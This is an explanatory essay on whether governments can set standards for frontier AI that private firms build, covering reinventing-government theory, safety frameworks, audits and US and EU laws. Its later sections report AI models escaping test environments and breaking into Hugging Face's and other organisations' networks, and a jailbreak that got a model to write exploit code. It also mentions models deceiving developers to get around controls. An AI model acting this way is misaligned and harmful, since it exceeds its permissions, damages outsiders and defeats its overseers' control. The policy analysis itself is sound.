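# Steering and rowing in the governance of frontier AI: can the state set standards while private firms build the systems?

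## What steering and rowing mean, and who does what in frontier AI

In public administration, steering an organised activity means setting its goals, limits and standards and enforcing them, while rowing means carrying it out. A town council is steering when it decides how often the streets should be swept and cuts the payment if they stay dirty. The street sweepers are rowing, whether the council or a contractor employs them. Much of the debate over the size of government since the 1980s has been about which of the two the state should keep.

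Private firms do almost all the rowing in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others build these systems, and no government has shown a comparable one of its own. A state that wants a say over them must therefore steer, unless it is ready to start building. People who study the question disagree about whether steering can work, partly because the builders already do much of it themselves.

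### Where the metaphor comes from

The metaphor of steering and rowing comes from E. S. Savas, an American scholar of privatisation. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, reprinted his remark that "The job of government is to steer, not to row, the boat." Savas pointed out that the word "government" goes back to a Greek verb for steering, but this proves nothing about what governments ought to do. He also claimed that delivering services is rowing and that governments are not very good at it, which is a claim that evidence could settle.

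David Osborne, a journalist, and Ted Gaebler, a consultant to local governments, made the remark the key idea of their book *Reinventing Government* (1992). City Journal reported that the book still topped Washington's local best-seller list more than a year after publication, that Bill Clinton's campaign had treated it as a "bible", and that Republican critics of bureaucracy also admired it. Osborne and Gaebler advised government to go on setting policy and paying for services, while firms and non-profit groups competed for contracts or citizens' vouchers to deliver them.

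The argument was partly about cost and partly about attention, and the second part bears more directly on AI. Education Week's *'Entrepreneurial Spirit' Is the Key To Reviving Schools, Book Argues* (1992) quoted the book's warning that "governments preoccupied with service delivery often abdicate this steering function", with school boards buried in contract negotiations as the example. On this view, officials who spend all day running a service have no time left to consider what direction it should take.

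New Zealand applied the idea to its whole government. *Creating Clarity of Purpose* (Osborne and Plastrik, 1997) reports that in 1984 the state owned and ran an eighth of the economy, including the telephones, the ports and most of the coal mines. The coal agency also regulated coal mining, so it licensed its private competitors. From 1987 the government turned its businesses into corporations and then sold many of them. Ministers were to set policy goals and buy the outputs they wanted, from departments or from anyone else, and managers were to decide how to produce them. Two laws, passed in 1988 and 1989, applied this split to the remaining departments. The government divided the transport department, which had 4,000 employees, into five organisations that provided particular services, such as accident investigation, and a ministry of fewer than 50 people that advised the minister.

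Osborne and Plastrik tell this as a success story, and Osborne had a slogan to defend, so their productivity figures need a second source. Two details are useful even if the figures are unreliable. Geoffrey Palmer, then deputy prime minister, recalled that the new ministers had found they were not really in control of their departments, so state ownership and a state workforce had not enabled them to steer. The second detail is that a ministry of fewer than 50 people directed work that had occupied thousands. Osborne and Plastrik do not dwell on whether so small a staff can know enough to judge what it buys.

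Critics attacked the metaphor early. A hostile 1994 review in The American Prospect pointed out that American governments had contracted work out for decades, and that the Pentagon, which steers while private companies develop and build its weapons, had suffered chronic cost overruns and a good deal of corruption as a result. Courts had convicted and heavily fined several contractors, yet no major one had gone out of business since the Second World War, and the government had bailed some out. The example is apt because a buyer that has only a few possible suppliers, and needs them all, cannot credibly threaten to go elsewhere.

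In 2000, Robert and Janet Denhardt, two American scholars of public administration, asked whether governments in their rush to steer had forgotten who owns the boat. They answered that citizens own it, and that officials should serve citizens and help them work out shared aims instead of claiming the steering for themselves.

### Three kinds of state

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, turned the metaphor into a short history in an article of 2000, *The New Regulatory State and the Transformation of Criminology*. He distinguished three stages:

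- Under the nightwatchman state, which confined itself largely to keeping order and protecting property, civil society did most of the steering and most of the rowing.
- The Keynesian state of the mid-twentieth century, which takes its name from the economist John Maynard Keynes, rowed a great deal. It ran services and industries directly, but it steered the rest of society only weakly.
- The new regulatory state, which took shape from the 1980s, steers while others row. It sells or contracts out the work and sets up regulators to watch the people who do it.

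These are simplified types, and real countries mix them. New Zealand's reforms closely fit the move from the Keynesian to the regulatory stage, but policing fits less well. Bayley and Shearing (2001), in *The New Structure of Policing*, a study for the US Department of Justice, noted that governments have effectively monopolised policing for only the past 100 to 200 years. In England, policing stayed largely in private hands until well into the nineteenth century, and Prussia let its landed aristocracy police their own estates until 1871. That matches Braithwaite's opening stage. But when private policing grew again in the late twentieth century, Bayley and Shearing judged that governments had mostly been trying to catch up. Private firms had begun rowing before anyone had planned how the state would steer them.

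Governments paid for much of the academic research behind frontier AI, but no state ran the industry and then handed it over to private firms. When a government sells its telephone company, some of its officials know how the exchanges work because the government used to run them. No ministry has a comparable group of people who once trained frontier models for the public.

### Auspices and providers

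Savas's slogan takes it for granted that the hand on the tiller is the state's. Bayley and Shearing's vocabulary does not. They call those who decide that a service is needed, and on what terms, its *auspices*, and those who deliver it its *providers*. Either can be public or private, which gives four combinations:

| | Public provider | Private provider |
|---|---|---|
| **Public auspices** | A city's own police force patrols its streets | Municipalities in Montreal hire private guards to add to the metropolitan police's patrols |
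| **Private auspices** | An American business pays the police department for uniformed off-duty officers | The homeowners of a gated community hire a security company |

"Privatisation" usually suggests the top right-hand cell, where government still gives the orders. The slogan leaves out the bottom row, where private parties give them. For example, the owner of a shopping centre decides who may enter, what they may wear and how they must behave, on premises the public uses every day, and the guards enforce the owner's rules.

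Bayley and Shearing also describe government requirements that fit none of the four cells. Banks must move cash in approved ways, airlines must inspect hand baggage, and sporting events must have private guards. In each case a private body wants the activity, pays for it and carries it out, while the state sets some of the terms.

Frontier AI resembles the bank van more than the Montreal patrol, because no government commissioned the leading models, and private investors and customers pay for them. The tools Osborne and Gaebler had in mind, contracts and vouchers, depend on public spending. A council, for example, can stop paying a bad contractor. But a government is just one large customer among many for an AI developer. To steer more than the work it buys, it has to use law, persuasion or orders.

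### Models, frameworks and audits

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer on someone's behalf. A frontier developer is a firm that trains such models, which involves running enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of numerical settings and repeatedly adjusting the settings to improve the output. Because the standard for "most capable" keeps changing, lawmakers have looked for a threshold they can measure. In 2025, California's legislature set its threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training.

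Engineers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do, rather than building in each ability separately. This makes it harder for anyone outside the firm to set standards. To write a sensible limit on, say, help with breaking into computer networks, outsiders need some way to measure that ability, and until shortly before release the developer is normally the only one with access to the model.

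Developers have responded with safety frameworks, documents in which they state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The developer typically names a few areas of danger, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describes a level of ability in each that would call for stronger precautions. It then commits to testing for that level and sets out what must follow if a model reaches it, such as tighter security around the model, restrictions on who may use it, or a delay. This is steering in the strict sense. The developer picks the dangers, thresholds, tests and consequences, and it can rewrite the document. Legislators in California and elsewhere have begun to require such documents, but firms still decide most of the content.

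An audit is an examination of a firm's systems or conduct, against stated criteria, by people who do not answer to those who did the work. It is broader than a test of a model. A tester might spend a week writing prompts to get past a model's safeguards (this is called red-teaming, and a prompt that succeeds is a jailbreak). An auditor checks whether the firm ran the tests it promised, whether the results support its conclusions, and whether it then did what its framework required. An audit's value depends on what the auditor may see, whose criteria apply and who reads the findings. In October 2026 Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's new task force on AI, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. An auditor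 who reports only to the board gives the public very little information, so the public would rely heavily on officials to verify compliance and enforce the rules.

### Who does what

The list below shows roughly how the work is divided in late 2026. It leans towards the United States, where most frontier developers are headquartered. The European Union and some American states impose binding duties covering parts of it.

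| Task | Kind of work | Who mainly does it | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Steering | Developers, in their safety frameworks | Seek voluntary commitments; overrule a firm in rare cases |
| Writing technical standards | Steering | Developers, through the tests and thresholds they choose | Publish mostly voluntary guidance |
| Building | Rowing | Developers | Fund research and buy products |
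| Testing | Rowing, though the results feed decisions about risk | Developers, with outside testers they bring in | Test some models before release, largely by agreement |
| Deploying | Rowing | Developers and the cloud companies that resell access | Restrict access in rare cases |
| Investigating incidents | Steering | Developers first | Question firms and press for repairs; Washington is considering compulsory reports |
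| Ordering a stop | Steering | Developers, by their own decision | The US government forced one in June 2026 |

Private firms appear in every row of the table. Their role in the rowing tasks fits the slogan. Their role in the steering tasks puts developers in a position similar to that of New Zealand's coal agency, which both ran mines and set terms for mining, although that agency belonged to the state.

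Washington's main move of the autumn did not change that arrangement. On 29 September 2026, six leading companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists their commitments: internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop them from hacking, an internal team to check that the controls work, and outside audits and evaluations. The commitments are voluntary, and President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". His June order for government scrutiny of frontier models before public release was also voluntary.

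Industry may also set technical standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let leading AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton heads the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Its report is due in 120 days, at the start of February 2027, and will cover standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the effort lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority, which is a fair description of its legal footing so far.

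The government talks about incidents more forcefully than it can act on them. Between May and August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) being tested at Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton told an interviewer that officials had immediately instructed the company to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said. The company still had to find and fix the problem itself. In October, the task force was considering whether developers should have a federal duty to report such events.

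The stop of June 2026 is the clearest case of a government steering. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic says that in the preceding weeks its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities, and Anthropic judged that result good enough to launch.

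Three days later the US government decided otherwise. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export control directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers, who had reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify certain software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Mythos 5 returned only for a limited number of vetted American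 organisations.

So a state that builds no frontier models took one off the market within days of its release, but the way it did so is less reassuring for anyone hoping that it can set standards. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The instrument fitted badly, because a rule about foreigners also shut out American customers. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The firm argued that rival models could find the same flaws, and that hardly anyone could release a frontier model if every isolated jailbreak led to a withdrawal. Anthropic had good reason to play the problem down, and the government may have known things it did not put in the letter. Still, if a firm learns of a limit only after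 crossing it, the next developer has little guidance on how to design a model that complies.

Anthropic also built the fix, though it worked with the Commerce Department and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The fix is a filter that detects prompts of the reported kind and sends them to an older model. The figure for its effectiveness, more than 99 per cent of test cases blocked, also comes from Anthropic.

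Four positions on this division of labour have serious defenders. The first is that the state can set binding standards for work it does not do itself, as it has long done for aircraft and medicines, if it pays for the expertise and takes the legal powers. The second is that government should decide the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to check developers against them. The third is that most standards should be left to firms, customers and courts. Its defenders can borrow a doubt that a commentator raised about Osborne's metaphor in the Cato Institute's *reinventing government*: if government rows so poorly, why trust it with the steering, which matters far more? The fourth is that standards for private builders will not be enough, however well officials write them. Its defenders want the state to build its own systems, to bind developers to public purposes through their charters,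 or to ban some systems outright.

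## The case that the state can set standards while firms build

Those who want the state to set standards are content for private firms to go on building frontier AI. The firms have the engineers, the computers and the investors, and they work faster than a ministry would. But a firm can set limits only for itself. If one developer holds back a dangerous model, a competitor can release a similar one soon afterward, and only the state has the authority to bind both.

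In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model only to a limited set of vetted organisations because it was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats this as responsible but adds that no authority could have compelled the decision, and that another company might have decided differently for commercial reasons. David Beier, once the chief domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, argues in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* that voluntary standards work only under a credible threat of regulation. He cites the 2008 financial crisis as an example of what happens without that threat, and he wants Congress to write detailed safety rules.

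The position also has precedent. Boeing builds airliners, but the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type before airlines can fly passengers on it. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the results justify selling the drug. In finance, the regulator relies more on how a firm manages itself. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, describes the three layers of control that Australia's financial regulator expects. Managers identify and limit the risks in their own business, and may not pass that responsibility to anyone else. Specialist risk staff, independent of those managers, challenge their work. Independent reviewers report every year on whether the institution has followed its risk framework, and every three years on whether the framework is suitable.

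These precedents only partly support the position, because regulators of aircraft and medicines can refuse a product before anyone buys it, and none of the AI laws described below requires that kind of approval. Aviation also shows the risk of letting firms certify their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes killed 346 people before the agency grounded the aircraft in 2019.

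### From standard to sanction

Holding somebody else's work to a standard takes four steps: setting the standard, disclosure, inspection and sanction. Suppose a developer promises to test how much each new model helps with making biological weapons, and to withhold any model that helps too much. The law first makes this promise a duty, either by prescribing the tests or by requiring the developer to keep its word. The developer then discloses which tests it ran, the results and what it decided. Next, an outsider checks the disclosure against the firm's records or repeats some of the tests. If the developer skipped or misreported the tests, an official fines it or asks a court to do so.

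A failure at one step weakens the rest. An attorney general cannot sue over a skipped test that nobody has discovered, and an inspector who discovers one achieves little if no penalty follows.

Regulators then have to decide how much pressure to put on a firm, and when. The best-known answer is the enforcement pyramid from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, who described the new regulatory state. The regulator starts at the broad base with persuasion, explaining the problem and asking the firm to fix it. If the firm stalls, the regulator sends a formal warning, then seeks a civil fine, then a criminal penalty. Near the top it suspends the firm's licence, and at the top it revokes the licence. The pyramid narrows because the regulator should need each step less often than the one below. When a firm starts to cooperate, the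 regulator moves back down.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to start gently and escalate when a firm resists. A regulator that punishes every lapse spends heavily on litigation and antagonizes firms that would have complied anyway, while one that relies only on persuasion gives less scrupulous firms no reason to listen. Escalating in response to resistance suits both kinds of firm, and the regulator does not need to know in advance which kind it is dealing with.

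All of this depends on a credible top sanction. A manager who receives a polite request will consider how the regulator could escalate if the company ignores it. If the worst outcome is a fine the company would hardly notice, the manager has no reason to comply. A very severe sanction can fail too. If an agency's only serious sanction is to close a firm down, it may never be able to do so because too many customers depend on the firm, and the firm's managers will know this. So the regulator needs a top sanction it is willing to use, and enough milder steps that it seldom has to use it.

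### Design, performance and management

The standard at the start of this process can take three forms, which differ in how much they leave to the firm.

A design standard prescribes a feature or a method. For example, SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Inspectors can check a design standard fairly easily because the feature is either there or missing. But the standard commits everyone to the engineering that legislators had in mind when they wrote it, and AI engineering changes quickly.

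A performance standard sets the required result and lets the firm choose the method. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026, is close to such a standard. A provider might comply by filtering requests, removing material from the training data or blocking the finished images. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the European Commission is still taking comments on how the ban applies.

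Performance standards need a measurable result. Fry explains that Europe's meat inspectors have one because they can test for Salmonella and other bacteria that make people ill. Nobody can test in the same way for the probability that a model will help someone carry out a biological attack. Drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, Fry argues that the risks of some AI technologies are so uncertain that nobody can calculate either the probability or the size of the harm. If that is right, performance standards will be hardest to write for the catastrophic dangers that worry legislators most.

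Management-based regulation avoids the difficulty by requiring a firm to write and follow a risk plan, without fixing what the plan must contain. It suits a legislature that can neither specify the right method nor measure the right result. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to define the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not set them. Two developers could both comply even if one considered a model dangerous once it gave real help to a biology student and the other waited until it helped an expert.

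In the 1980s Braithwaite proposed a similar arrangement called enforced self-regulation. Each firm would write its own rules, a regulator would approve them or send them back if they were too weak, and the state would punish breaches. The American state laws on frontier AI also punish firms that break their own rules, but they don't require a regulator to approve the rules first.

### What the laws require

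Four sets of rules matter most. California's rules have applied since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's since August. New York and Illinois have enacted laws that start to apply in 2027.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ training operations or on designation | Technical documentation and a copyright policy; in the heavier tier also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
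| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours and a registration duty | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
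| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audits from 1 January 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | An auditor hired by the developer; the state emergency agency; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The harms include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, and the AI Office can apply the rules to a smaller model if it considers the model dangerous enough. But the duties are loosely worded, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. For example, the code sets deadlines for incident reports that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to someone's health. It also requires outside evaluators, unless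 the developer's model resembles one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts. So even in Europe, developers decide much of what counts as adequate care.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That gives it sanctions at the bottom, middle and top of an enforcement pyramid. It has started at the bottom, with the AI Office sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

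The Commission took a more pointed step in October, when its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety measures, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of their models. It had emerged over the summer that, during testing, one of OpenAI's models had got out of its test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that Anthropic's models had broken into the networks of three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' earlier, voluntary explanations inadequate, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. On 15 October, when that article appeared, the Commission was still gathering evidence and had published no finding or penalty.

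The inquiry may depend on whether the Act applies at all. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude accidents in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. A court may have to decide this. The question matters well beyond these two companies, because a model can do damage before it reaches the market.

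Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, noted that the AI Office's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when the powers took effect. On 2 December, the Commission sent another round of information requests, about apps that undress people in photographs. It used a different law, the Digital Services Act, and wrote to Google, Apple and Meta about what their app stores, search engine and other services make available.

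California's law has become the pattern for the other two states. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, security for unreleased models, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. The act protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report dangers or violations.

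The law's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones, with revenue of $500 million or less, must also report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about their models. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm on a catastrophic scale (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The break-in at Hugging Face probably would not count, since it injured nobody and happened during an evaluation.

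Outsiders can even find it hard to tell who must comply. In May 2026, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS could identify only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google very likely had some too, so the count probably reflects how little developers publish about training. California's legislators seem to have foreseen the problem. They told the state's Department of Technology that when it recommends updates to the definitions, it should aim for ones that outsiders can verify.

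The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds an office whose running costs large developers must share, which goes some way towards the condition that the state pay for its own expertise. The office can make rules and may consider asking for more reporting than the act lists. The act also forbids a large developer to build, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. A company with $500 million in revenue that did not file for a year would owe $365,000 plus those fees.

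Illinois went furthest on inspection. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, made it the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

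The auditor mainly reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following the developer's own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. The act does not require anyone to check whether the framework's thresholds are sensible, so it has no equivalent of the three-yearly review that Australian banks undergo. Officials may not see the full audit report either, because the developer sends the state a redacted copy and the right to see the report on request is also subject to redactions.

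An American enforcement pyramid would have to combine the powers of different governments. The states can require disclosure and seek civil penalties, but none of the three laws lets an official hold back a model because it is dangerous. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could incur one, although several violations could bring several penalties. The federal government's June export order against Claude Fable 5 was a much stronger sanction, but it was not the last step in a series of warnings. The EU gives the full range of these powers to one institution, the Commission. The Commission has not yet shown that it would restrict a leading model on which European businesses depend, and developers may well doubt that it would.

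### Writing down what firms already do

The main objection to these laws is that they change very little. Legislators in both California and New York come close to conceding this in the statutes. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledge that major developers have "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". If Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing such documents before any legislature asked for them, the state can look as if it is only approving what the firms had chosen to do.

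The history of the bills strengthens the objection. CSIS finds that the more demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. None of the later state bills that CSIS compared includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition, and also dropped a ban on deploying high-risk models. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Existing industry practice is also a low standard to copy. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, a group that assesses developers' risk management, in which the best company scored 34 per cent.

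Defenders reply that a published promise is worth more once a court can enforce it. A developer that broke its own framework used to risk embarrassment, but in California the Attorney General can now sue it without proving that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. The laws also bind firms that had promised less. The same finding in SB 53 states that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, and under the laws a company can no longer choose to publish nothing. Developers also cannot easily limit their compliance to three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the combined effect as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate the same models in those states and across the country.

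This reply is good as far as it goes, but the firm still decides what it promises. A developer that finds a threshold inconvenient can raise it, publish the new version within 30 days and explain why. If it is honest and follows the version in force, it has probably broken no law. Enforcement may even lead firms to promise less, because once a breach can bring a penalty, company lawyers have a reason to replace "we will not release" with "we will consider whether to release". New York's requirement that developers describe their approach "in detail" counters this a little, as does publication, since journalists and competitors can compare versions.

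The better argument for these laws may be that legislators can tighten them. The deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days in California to 72 hours in New York, and the penalty for repeat violations tripled. Illinois restored the outside scrutiny that the other two states had dropped, though only as an audit of compliance. Each legislature started from a text that another had passed. Beier supports SB 53 as a good start that a similar federal law could replace.

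Federal legislation could also end the process. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026, builds on the same core duties as the state laws and adds independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers with the government's approval. CSIS reports that it would also suspend the states' power to regulate AI development for three years. In late November, Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie listed several bipartisan proposals in Congress that had not become law, covering compulsory audits, testing before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems.

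## The case for licensing private bodies to do part of the regulating

American state laws on frontier AI do not require anyone outside a firm to judge whether its safety framework is good enough. Illinois will require an auditor, but even the auditor will not have to decide this. A government could hire engineers to make the judgement, or it could license private specialists to do so and require developers to pay them. A growing number of American legislators prefer the second option.

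*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the best-known version of the idea. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the firms such a scheme would regulate, and was at OpenAI when the two first circulated the proposal in December 2019. They expanded it in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2026.

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and officials find it hard to turn an aim such as fair hiring into technical requirements for a machine-learning system. Governments have therefore tended, they say, to leave the detail to outside standard-setting organisations, and people from industry end up deciding how much risk or unfairness the public should accept. Hadfield and Clark want governments to make those choices and private regulators to compete over how to carry them out.

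### A market in regulators

In a regulatory market, the government states the outcome it wants. This might be a number, such as a ceiling on the fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI system approves, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome, and every bank or employer within the scheme must buy the services of a licensed regulator. That regulator writes requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. The government audits the regulator and can withdraw its licence if its clients fail to achieve the outcome.

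Licensing private regulators extends Savas's division of labour to regulation itself. Private firms would inspect AI systems as well as build them, while the state would set the goals and keep the power to dismiss an inspector. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, the first version of the proposal, Clark and Hadfield (2020) argue that this is not self-regulation, because the government, not the regulated firm, decides what regulation must achieve.

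Competition is meant to push licensed regulators to invent better tools. If two regulators both keep fraud below the ceiling, a bank will choose the cheaper or less intrusive one. A regulator might, for example, build software that continually samples a bank's transactions instead of sending people to read files. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would ever build such tools. They also expect a successful regulator to seek licences in many countries, which would spread common methods without a treaty.

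The scheme depends on the government being able to tell a good regulator from a bad one, which will be harder for frontier AI than Hadfield and Clark's examples suggest. Fraudulent payments, car accidents and hiring decisions happen often enough for a government to count them. The 2020 paper's worked example was commercial drones whose AI someone might trick with specially crafted inputs, and a government could test for this weakness. But if a private regulator's clients have caused no frontier AI catastrophe in five years, the regulator may be excellent or merely lucky. Developers would then have little basis for choosing between regulators except price and convenience, and convenience favors the regulator that requires the least of them.

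A government could test private regulators directly, perhaps by planting flaws in a model and counting how many each regulator finds. But it would then need people who can plant realistic flaws in a frontier model. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets will not suit every case.

### Opting in for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. Government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer could choose to submit to one of them. If that body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would gain protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) arising from its customers' misuse of its models. Dean Ball wrote the paper while a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that has since turned the idea into model legislation.

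Suppose a fraudster uses a model to empty a pensioner's bank account, and the pensioner sues the developer for making the fraud too easy. Under Ball's scheme, a certified developer would be protected from that suit. The protection would not cover breaches of civil-rights or consumer-protection law.

Ball also wants the private bodies to examine firms instead of individual models. Developers now update their models almost weekly, and he says that thresholds based on a model's characteristics had missed some of the new "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability in later stages of training. A firm is easier to identify, and an inspector can probably learn more about its next model from its habits than from testing its last one.

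An opt-in scheme reaches only the developers that think the liability shield is worth the scrutiny. A firm with few assets, or one confident that courts would reject such claims anyway, can stay out. When a private body certifies a careless developer, the victims lose a claim they might have won. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among the private bodies, but the shield makes any failure of those safeguards more harmful.

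Fathom now argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that participation should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It adds that a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the compulsory one. That is awkward for the case for regulatory markets, because private regulators were expected to outperform a ministry by competing with each other.

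### California dropped the shield

California considered Ball's bargain and then enacted something much weaker. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the Attorney General to designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. One version created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to rebut it, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators later dropped that and proposed a state commission instead. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced standards for developers that went well beyond it.

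Amendments of 24 August 2026 removed both the commission and the state-written standards, and BSA, a trade group for software companies, approved of the change. The Senate accepted the amended bill 37 to 0 on 30 August.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), including expertise in assessing AI risks, and to write procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so the developer gets neither immunity nor a presumption in its favour.

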